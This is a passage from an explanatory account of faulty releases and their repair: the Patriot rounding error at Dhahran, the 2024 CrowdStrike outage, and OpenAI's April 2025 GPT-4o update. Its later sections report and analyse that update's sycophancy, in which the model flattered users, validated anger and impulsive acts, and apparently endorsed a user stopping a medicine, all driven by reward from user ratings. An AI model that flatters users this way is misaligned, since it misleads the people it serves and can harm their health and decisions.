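Nobody knows exactly how much harm the torpedo's faults did, and there is no figure comparable to the 26 deaths on the welded ships. In 1942 American submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed to have sunk 211 ships, but Defense Media Network says a post-war check of Japanese records reduced that number to 109. Some of the misses were due to bad aim or bad luck, and the magnetic exploder certainly sank some ships that a contact exploder would have missed. The Naval Submarine League's chronology quotes a consensus among submariners that a reliable torpedo would have shortened the war and saved many American lives. That is plausible,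 though the submariners were hardly neutral.

The Navy removed several captains from command for poor results, although some of them had been firing torpedoes that did not work. It also lost the use of the magnetic exploder, because submariners would not trust the improved versions that the Bureau had ready by the autumn of 1943. According to NavWeaps, this distrust lasted for as long as thirty years after the war.

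## The Patriot missile software fix that reached Dhahran a day late

Programmers can correct a weapon's software much faster than a workshop can make new firing pins, but the correction still has to reach the weapon. On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding about 100. Thirteen of the dead came from a single reserve unit that purified water (Kozaryn, 2001, *Scud Alert*). Alpha Battery, a Patriot anti-missile unit protecting the nearby air base, never fired because a software fault had made its radar look for the Scud in the wrong place. The Army had already written a correction, which arrived the next day.

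GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), for which investigators checked the Army's explanation against the program itself, gives the fullest account. The Army's own investigators were less certain, saying that a software fault was the most likely reason but that nobody would ever know the exact reason for sure, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents.

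### An aircraft defence sent to stop missiles

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. Crews were supposed to move often to avoid detection and run the system for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia they stayed at fixed sites to guard them against Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as the aircraft Patriot was built for.

In the 1980s, developers began adapting Patriot for use against missiles, but when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it still could not engage the longer-range Scud that Iraq had built. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, says the Army and its main contractor changed the software in less than a week. Only three of the improved PAC-2 missiles existed. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, recounts that soldiers took all three, still stenciled "experimental,"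 from a test range. The battery that took them to Saudi Arabia had been due to test Patriot against missiles that August or September, its former commander says in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Scud Buster* (2021).

This haste is easy to justify, since the alternative was no defence against Scuds. The Army also modified the system's software six times during the conflict.

### How a tenth of a second became half a kilometre

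When Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later. The radar then processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time since the radar had last detected it. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 1/10 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where 1/10 never ends, much as 1/3 never ends in decimal:

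1/10 = 0.0001100110011001100110011…

Patriot's registers, the small stores a computer uses for arithmetic, were only 24 bits long. The computer kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest, so its value for 1/10 was slightly too small:

error per tenth of a second = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, multiplies this error by the running time. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and so

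error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The errors and distances in the table below are from GAO. The last column extrapolates from the Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours, assuming the shift grows in proportion to running time.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage |
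|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials in the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, five times as long as it takes to reach that shift. The shift distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, matching the figures Davis gave for Iraq's version. At the lower speed of 3,750 miles per hour that GAO quotes elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

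The clock error should have had little effect, because tracking a missile requires only the time between two radar pulses. Suppose the pulses are one second apart and the system has been running for 100 hours. If both readings are 0.34 seconds low, the errors nearly cancel, and the difference is wrong by about a millionth of a second. The computer scientist Robert Skeel offered an explanation in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. During one of the wartime modifications, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count into seconds. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one and get 1.34 seconds instead of 1.

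Skeel doesn't name his source for this, and it isn't in GAO's report, but it is the best available explanation of why the drift mattered. If he is right, the rounding error was nearly harmless in the original code, which was about 20 years old, and became dangerous when hurried programmers corrected only part of that code.

### Five days to write, ten days to deliver

The fault came to light because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled and sent in detailed evidence. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to use their portable ones because they feared that a recorder might make the system shut down unexpectedly.

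| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives the Israeli data |
| 16 February | The office releases software that corrects the time calculation |
| 21 February | The office warns users about "very long run times" and says new software is coming |
| 23 February | The software leaves McGuire Air Force Base in the United States |
| 24 February | The software reaches Riyadh, the Saudi capital |
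| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The software reaches Dhahran |

The departure date and the stop in Riyadh come from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which cites no source for them. The Seattle Times, drawing on Army documents, also reported that the software tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The other dates come from the GAO.

The correction took five days to write and ten to deliver. Seven of those ten days passed before the software left the United States, and two more passed after it reached Saudi Arabia. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport took time in a war. That is surely part of the explanation, but nobody seems to have had a reason to put the tape on the first available aircraft. The technicians considered the fix minor compared with the other improvements they were making, and an Army report said they gave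 it no significance because they had seen no earlier tracking problem of this kind.

After delivery, each battery still had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install the new software. The repair time for Alpha Battery was therefore at least 15 days, compared with about 12 weeks for the Mark 14's contact exploder. The detection time is less certain because Skeel does not date the incomplete modification, but it was at most about six months, since the wartime changes began in August 1990.

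The Project Office only partly detected the problem on 11 February. It recognised that the system lost accuracy over time and promptly corrected the calculation, but it did not recognise that the same error would eventually leave a battery unable to track Scuds at all.

### Why nobody restarted the computer

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error by setting the clock back to zero. Restarting a battery every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day and kept the shift at or below 20%.

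Every battery running that version of the software had the same fault, but it disabled only those that ran for about 20 hours or more without a break. Many crews usually switched the computer off briefly after several hours, according to The Seattle Times, but did not know that this helped. A crew's routine could therefore hide the fault or expose it, much as the weather did with the welded ships.

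The Project Office did not specify in its 21 February warning how long "very long" was. It had not worked this out, though the Israeli data made the calculation simple. A shift of 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours. Officials, who had dismissed the Israeli experience as atypical, told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. That was a poor assumption for batteries at fixed sites, whose crews had reason to keep them running while Scuds might be coming.

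The accounts conflict over whether there was a warning. According to the newspaper report of August 1991, operators received no alert bulletins. GAO, reporting six months later, gives the date and contents of the message, so the office probably did send one. Either way, the crews got no instruction to restart every few hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO never says whether Patriot's requirements specified a maximum running time.

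Alpha Battery's last unbroken run had lasted 100 hours by the evening of 25 February, so it began on the afternoon of 21 February, at about the time the Project Office sent its warning. By around midday on 22 February, the range gate had shifted too far for the battery to track a Scud. The battery stayed on for the next three days but could not defend against Scuds.

The battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, watched the attack on a monitor in his bunker. He could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking the Scud as it came within about 20 miles of the air base. At 2,000 metres per second a missile covers 20 miles in about 16 seconds, so a restart at that point would have come too late.

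### What a network connection would have changed

With a reliable data link to every battery, the Project Office could have sent the correction on 16 February, nine days before the attack. Even if installation had taken a few days, Alpha Battery could have had the new software before its last run began. Most of the delay came after the correction existed, so a data link would probably have prevented this failure, though it would have helped much less with the Mark 14.

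However, the Project Office didn't strictly need a link fast enough to send software. It sent users a message four days before the attack, and that message could have included the instruction "restart every eight hours." The message gave no such interval, though the office could have calculated one ten days before sending it. A network would have sped up delivery, but it would not have shown the Project Office that the fault was urgent.

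The soldiers might have died even if Patriot had tracked the Scud correctly. The Army at first credited Patriot with shooting down nearly every Scud it faced, and by February 1992 the project manager claimed success against about 70%. Davis testified that the records did not support even the lower figure. GAO's later *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9% of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16%. These percentages measure how good the evidence was, so the true success rate could have been higher. The software fix would have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire, but the odds of a hit are unknown.

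In 1991 a link to every battery would have been hard to provide. The batteries were spread over about 1,000 miles, and *The Patriot Air Defense System* reports that their radios lacked the range to receive even a Scud launch warning from the brigade's command post. Better communications have made this easier, but an enemy can still jam a link or try to send false software through it, so armed forces may keep a weapon disconnected on purpose. Some military software must also be recertified after a change.

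Commanders can also have good reasons to refuse an update that has already arrived. Installing one took a Patriot out of action for an hour or two, and crews had only minutes of warning of a Scud. The six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and ports could in principle have taken turns installing it, but each defended an area only about 6 to 12 miles across, so switching one off could leave a gap. On the evening of the attack, a second battery on the airfield was already out of operation, according to *February 25th Attack on Dhahran*, an account reposted on an internet forum.

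A new software version may also introduce a new fault, as the incomplete time correction probably did. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems, and reported it in September 1991, after the war. A commander who received the tape on 24 February would have had to choose between a certain loss of protection for an hour or two and continuing to run with a fault that the Project Office considered minor. With that information, the commander could reasonably have waited for a quieter day to install it, but the battery would have remained unable to track a Scud.

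## The CrowdStrike update that disabled 8.5 million computers

The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran. By 2024 a company could send a file to millions of computers in about an hour. On 19 July of that year CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent an update file that crashed millions of them. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers were unusable for days. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

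The software that failed was a conventional security program, not a language model. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, uses machine-learning models to look for signs of an attack, but the faulty file was a separate set of search patterns. The case is relevant here because it is the clearest example of fast delivery spreading the same fault to many computers.

### A list with 20 entries and a request for the 21st

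CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. Falcon uses a program called the sensor, which runs on each customer's computer. CrowdStrike sends the sensor small "channel files" containing the patterns of activity to look for. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to watch named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another and which attackers can abuse. Channel File 291 contained the patterns of named-pipe activity to look for.

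CrowdStrike's engineers had written a definition that let each pattern set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because, until July, every pattern of this type that CrowdStrike released had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor didn't need to look up the missing one.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position. The sensor tried to read the 21st entry of a list in the computer's memory that had only 20. It read the data just past the end of the list and treated it as the address of a piece of text. That address was invalid, so the attempt to read the text failed.

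When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. Security companies put software in the kernel because it can monitor everything that happens on the machine from there and is harder for attackers to switch off.

CrowdStrike had several chances to find the mismatch.

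| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building version 7.11 of the sensor | No step compared the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 values in the code |
| Automated tests, a fixed set of 12 cases | Every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Four releases in March and April | Every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position |
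| Content Validator, a program that checks each file before release | It compared the file with the definition, which had 21 fields, and not with the code, which supplied only 20 values |

The validator relied on the same definition as the engineers who wrote the patterns, so it missed the mismatch, much as the depth recorder at Newport had missed the torpedo's error because it shared it. The four successful releases didn't show that the program was sound either, since none of them used the broken part. The mismatch was on customers' computers for almost five months without doing harm. Like the rounding error in the Patriot, it became dangerous when somebody changed something else.

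CrowdStrike did have some reason to trust its validator. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president of the company, testified at a hearing in September 2024 that CrowdStrike had used the validator for over a decade, that it released 10 to 12 of these updates every day, and that to his knowledge this problem had never occurred before (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Ten years at 11 a day comes to about 40,000 updates. By the rule of thumb for trials given earlier, 40,000 releases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than about 1 in 13,000. At 11 releases a day, CrowdStrike would release 13,000 updates in a little over three years, so even a perfect ten-year record was compatible with a worldwide crash every three or four years.

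### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike already used staged rollout for new versions of the sensor. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version went first to the company's own computers, then to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to channel files. Once a file had passed the validator, CrowdStrike sent it to all customers in one session. Customers who had held back the latest sensor still received the file if their installed version was 7.11 or later.

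Meyers gave two reasons: CrowdStrike classed the channel files as configuration information, not code, and it wanted to deliver them quickly because threats can change from minute to minute. The first reason is weak. A channel file can't do anything by itself, but it determines which parts of the installed code run, and the July file triggered a comparison that the sensor had never made on a customer's machine. The second reason is better, since holding back a file for several hours leaves customers without the newest protection. But it hardly applies to this file, which was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike used the same fast route for all channel files, regardless of urgency.

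Whether the release was rushed depends on the definition. CrowdStrike completed all its usual tests for a channel file, and Meyers said that nobody had departed from the process, so the release was not rushed by the definition used for ships and torpedoes. But it did skip stages that the company considered necessary for its own code. Members of the committee also cited press reports in which former employees complained of rushed deadlines and said that the company put speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied this in writing and also denied that poor quality control had caused the outage. The mismatch itself is weak evidence either way, because a programmer with plenty of time can also miscount.

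The danger of sending such files to everyone was already known. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that in 2007 a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had also crashed its customers' computers. Symantec then began releasing updates in increments, moved code out of the kernel and built a mechanism that automatically restored a computer to a working state after an error. In 2024 CrowdStrike had no working version of these protections against a bad channel file. Swalwell asked whether the company had considered the Symantec case when it designed its own process, and Meyers did not indicate in his answers that it had.

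### 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, shortly after midnight on the American east coast, and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, so it detected the fault in less than 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout that period were unaffected. Because of the hour, these probably included many American office computers.

The repair took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure is close to a full recovery. But both percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, which makes the repair look faster than it was. CrowdStrike must have had at least 8.5 million Windows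 sensors in service, and 3% of that is 255,000, so a few hundred thousand computers may still have been down on 24 July. On 6 August the company's chief executive was still promising help to customers who had not recovered.

If withdrawing the update had repaired every computer at 05:27, the total downtime would have been at most 8.5 million × 78 minutes, or about 460,000 machine-days. Nobody has published the average downtime per computer, but if it was one day, the total was 8.5 million machine-days, about 18 times as large.

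Withdrawing the faulty file did not help most of the crashed machines, because it was already on their disks. Windows loads the kernel part of the sensor early in startup so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. On each restart, the sensor read the file and the computer crashed, usually before it could connect to the internet and download the good file. A restart would have fixed the Patriot at Dhahran, but here it loaded the same fault again.

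Rollback therefore needs a channel that the fault does not disable. CrowdStrike's channel depended on each computer running, so the good file it had ready by 05:27 was of little use on computers that the faulty file had already crashed.

Some computers recovered by themselves because they downloaded the corrected file before they could crash again. CrowdStrike told customers to plug the computer into a wired network before restarting it, since a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' encryption feature, that person might first need a recovery key. For a rented server in a data centre, which had no keyboard to use, technicians could detach its virtual disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file there and put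 the disk back.

These steps are not difficult, but someone had to repeat them on each machine, much as the Navy's workshops had to fit new firing pins one torpedo at a time. Representative Mike Ezell said that in rural Mississippi it could have taken days to get the right technician to the computer. CrowdStrike later supplied a USB stick that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced automated techniques that needed no one at the machine. On 23 July it added the file to a list of known threats, so that a crashing computer with a strong network connection could remove it. Meyers said that most of the recovery came after the company had automated the process. The channel still partly worked, but CrowdStrike had to invent a way of using it during the emergency.

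### Flights, operations and emergency calls

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that 3,000 flights were cancelled and 11,800 delayed, and that companies spent millions of hours on manual repairs. Hospitals cancelled operations, and some 911 emergency call centres could not work normally. AP reported that the outage also took television broadcasts off the air and disrupted banks and shops. It affected US government bodies too, including CISA, which leads the defence of civilian government networks. Airlines were still recovering on Saturday, the day after the release, when GeekWire reported that United expected further delays.

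The most widely quoted estimate of the outage's cost is $5.4 billion. Swalwell attributed it to Parametrix, an insurance company, which also estimated that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500. He did not explain how Parametrix calculated the figure or whose losses it included, so it is best treated as a rough guide. It works out to about $635 for each of the 8.5 million computers, which is plausible because one crashed computer can delay a whole flight.

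The damage was so large because the failures were concentrated. If the same number of crashes had been spread randomly across the world's Windows computers, a typical organisation would have lost fewer than one machine in a hundred and carried on with the rest. Instead, organisations that used CrowdStrike could lose most of their computers at once. Microsoft similarly attributes the broad impact to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. Among Windows computers that had a vulnerable version of the sensor and received the file, the correlation between failures must have been close to 1, since the sensor would crash as soon as Windows next reported a named pipe.

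Failures were less correlated across whole organisations. CrowdStrike had counted 298 of the Fortune 500 as customers in April 2024. If that count is right and a quarter of the Fortune 500, or 125 companies, had serious trouble, more than half of those customers escaped it. Many large organisations also have Apple or Linux computers, which the update did not affect. Representative Mark Green, the committee's chairman, thought American Airlines had kept part of its systems running because some of its equipment was different, though he did not sound certain.

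Repairing the computers could not undo all of the harm. Patients whose operations were cancelled had to wait for another date, and no one could later answer the emergency calls that had not got through. Criminals also exploited the need for manual repairs. By 22 July CrowdStrike had found a fake recovery manual that installed information-stealing software on the computers of people trying to fix them.

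CrowdStrike's losses seem to have been temporary. Its share price fell by 36% within two weeks, according to Computer Weekly, but had more than recovered a year later. At the hearing, Representative William Timmons argued that the threat of paying damages will deter companies from similar failures, but the recovery in CrowdStrike's share price suggests that investors did not expect the damages to be ruinous.

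### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike first addressed the mismatch. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, scheduled for general release by 9 August. It also corrected the number of values to 21, began testing every field with non-wildcard values, and hired two outside companies to review its code. The company describes the scenario as "now incapable of recurring." That may well be true of an error involving a 21st field, but it gives little assurance about other mistakes.

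Staged rollout protects against a wider range of faults. Channel files now go to CrowdStrike's own computers first, then to early adopters, then to other customers, with a pause at each stage to look for crashes. The July fault appeared so quickly that testing the update on a few of the company's own machines would almost certainly have revealed it. Even a first stage with 1% of the computers that crashed would have taken down 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

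Customers can also now choose to take channel files early, at general release, after a further delay, or not at all, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. An airline might update a few test computers first and keep its check-in desks a few updates behind, though those desks would then lack the latest information about attacks. A staged rollout still needs some customers to go first, because if they all wait, nobody outside CrowdStrike can discover the faults that its own computers don't reveal.

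Neither measure helps a machine that has already crashed. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) announced a self-recovery feature that detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and puts it into safe mode without anyone touching it. The repair starts on the machine itself and does not have to wait for a connection, which the outage showed was necessary. The feature resembles what Symantec had built after 2007. The evidence that it works is CrowdStrike's own account, which Euronews (2025) repeated on the anniversary of the outage. The feature may also give attackers a reason to provoke crashes, if the computer then starts up with less protection. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one criminal group regularly breaks into the kernel to disable security tools, and such a group might try this.

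Moving the sensor out of the kernel would reduce the damage from a bad file more directly, since a crash would then normally stop only the security program. Apple restricts kernel access on its computers, and Microsoft has been working with security companies on ways for their products to do more outside the kernel. CrowdStrike said in 2025 that it would adopt these methods if they proved as effective, but that kernel access remained critical for now. As long as the sensor runs in the kernel, an error in it can still crash the whole computer.

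## The flattering ChatGPT update that was rolled back in April 2025

The provider of a hosted model can replace it on its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike could not reach most of the computers it had crashed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI restored the previous version within about five days, and nobody had to repair users' computers.

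This is the best-documented rollback of a widely used AI model, mainly because OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a system outage, though he had found the company's first explanation thin. The account is still a company's description of its own mistake, and OpenAI described its diagnosis of the cause as an early assessment.

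The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they had typed. One person wrote on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae (2026). That is a single unverified post, but cases like it make flattery a safety problem.

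### How user ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Different signals can reward accuracy, safety or how much users like an answer. Sometimes no answer scores well on all of them, so the result depends on how much weight each signal has.

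The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update's other changes included fresher training data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

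A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers are invented. Let w be the weight of the user ratings, so that

total score = (1−w) × main signal + w × user ratings

Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. Then

flattering total − candid total = (1−w)(7−8) + w(9−5) = 5w − 1

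The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.2. Suppose that two separate changes each raise w from 0 to 0.15. Engineers who test either change alone will find that the model still gives candid answers. If they combine the two, w is 0.3, the flattering answer scores 7.6 against 7.1, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Real training has many more signals, and the effect of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

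### Why the checks passed

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results were generally good on its offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, along with questions on topics such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

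Before each release, experienced staff talk to the new model and judge how it behaves, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them specifically to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the last check, an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

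OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It chose the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call" and Willison considers the biggest mistake in the affair. A developer that stopped every release over a vague feeling would not release much, but OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering the testers. Nothing in its account suggests that the update was urgent.

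The A/B test was a staged rollout that measured the wrong thing. Many of the trial users must have encountered the flattery, but the company looked at whether they were pleased, and flattery pleases people. Adding more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose 52% of trial users prefer the flattering version. With 1,000 users, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. With 100,000 users, it is about 0.16 points, so the company could be almost certain that users preferred the flattering version, even though it was the worse model.

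Later research supports the idea that people like being flattered. A team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky tested 11 language models in a *Science* study, described in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people consistently preferred the flattering models. Any trial that measures user approval will therefore tend to favour flattery.

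OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it in A/B tests. If the ratings favoured flattery during training, they would favour it again in the tests.

Like CrowdStrike, OpenAI completed its usual checks, so this release was not rushed in the strict sense. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline either. The case is better evidence about how quickly a provider can recover from a bad release than about why companies hurry.

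### Three days to notice, two to reverse

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its staff watched user feedback and other early signs over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April they started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

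The detection time was therefore about three days and the repair time about two. The detection time is a little longer counting from the A/B test, whose dates OpenAI did not publish. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback began, much as setting torpedoes to run shallower had helped before the Navy could supply new parts.

Three days is quick for a fault that many people enjoyed. The large audience helped, but the flattery was also easy to notice. A model that flattered people half as much might have gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI had made detection harder by not announcing the update, which it expected to be subtle, and by publishing release notes with too little detail. Users who got a strange answer that weekend could not easily tell that the model had changed.

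A slower rollout might have helped too. If OpenAI had widened the release steadily over two weeks, only about a fifth of users would have had the new version by Sunday. But fewer users would also have made fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the fault.

### How many people had the flattering version

At the time OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Infobae. The rollout and the rollback each took about a day. Counting from the middle of one to the middle of the other gives about four days, and so

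exposure ≤ 500,000,000 × 4 = 2 billion user-days

This is a ceiling. A weekly user may open ChatGPT only once a week, and OpenAI's figure doesn't say how often people came back. If the average person used it on two days out of seven, which is a guess, the number of user-days on which somebody was actually talking to ChatGPT falls to

500,000,000 × 2/7 × 4 ≈ 570 million

The true figure was probably even lower, because ChatGPT offered other models besides GPT-4o. The estimate also assumes that Monday, when the new system prompt was in place, was as bad as Saturday.

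Even 570 million user-days is about 67 times the 8.5 million machine-days that would have been lost in the CrowdStrike outage if each computer had been down for a day. The typical harm was far smaller. The danger lay in rare conversations, such as the one about stopping a medicine, and nobody knows how many of those there were. To use another invented rate, if one user-day in a million led to a serious mistake that the previous version would not have encouraged, there would have been about 570 such mistakes.

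The rollback could not undo the advice the model had already given. Cheng and Jurafsky's team found that a single exchange with a flattering model reduced people's willingness to apologise or repair a conflict by up to 28%. Telling participants that the answer came from an AI made no difference. The experiments did not use the April update and do not show how long the effect lasts, so they are only indirect evidence that the update caused lasting harm.

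In April 2025, OpenAI removed the extra flattery that one update had added, but its models still flattered users. GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 were both among the 11 models in the study.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would announce small updates and might let volunteers try some models early. Listening to testers is probably the most useful of these changes, since they can notice faults that nobody has yet thought to measure. Volunteers may be less help because they too can enjoy being flattered.

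### Whether newer models lose the old faults

A rollback restores the previous version along with its older faults, and a developer needs a better model to remove those. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how often newer models do this. They took 50 widely cited findings about the behaviour of large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026, and called the finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained.

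| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Many of the expired findings concerned plain errors, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In a 2023 study, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fake, whereas recent models rarely invent any. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, gives an average of about 16 months between the publication of a flaw and its disappearance. Models stopped overcomplicating simple sums about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but they continued to describe Black women as resilient unusually often for more than three years.

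The results for sycophancy were mixed. Models have largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their praise now follows the user's preferences more closely than it did in the original study. The other two effects that grew stronger were models' preference for their own writing and their difficulty in producing random numbers. The two kinds of sycophancy probably changed differently because developers can check an answer about arithmetic or geography and train the model to stand by it, but it is much harder to judge how much praise a poem deserves. The flattery of April 2025 was mostly of the second kind, so it may not disappear by itself.

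These results are preliminary. Queen and Zou published them on their group's website on 2 November 2026 without peer review. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, defends this by arguing that months of review might have made the results stale. The choice of widely cited findings is a bigger limitation, because developers are likely to know about those faults and may even have trained their models on the published test questions. Obscure faults could well last longer. The 16 months also exclude the time the fault existed before publication.

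A fault fixed in the newest models can also persist for as long as people keep using older ones. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fake references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Less flattery and more errors

OpenAI was still working on flattery 18 months after the rollback. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and the cheap Go plan. In the release notes, as quoted by Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI promised more concise answers and less excessively flattering language. But in a safety report published the same day, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae. It still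 made fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for its tests on health questions, where higher scores are better.

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
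| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

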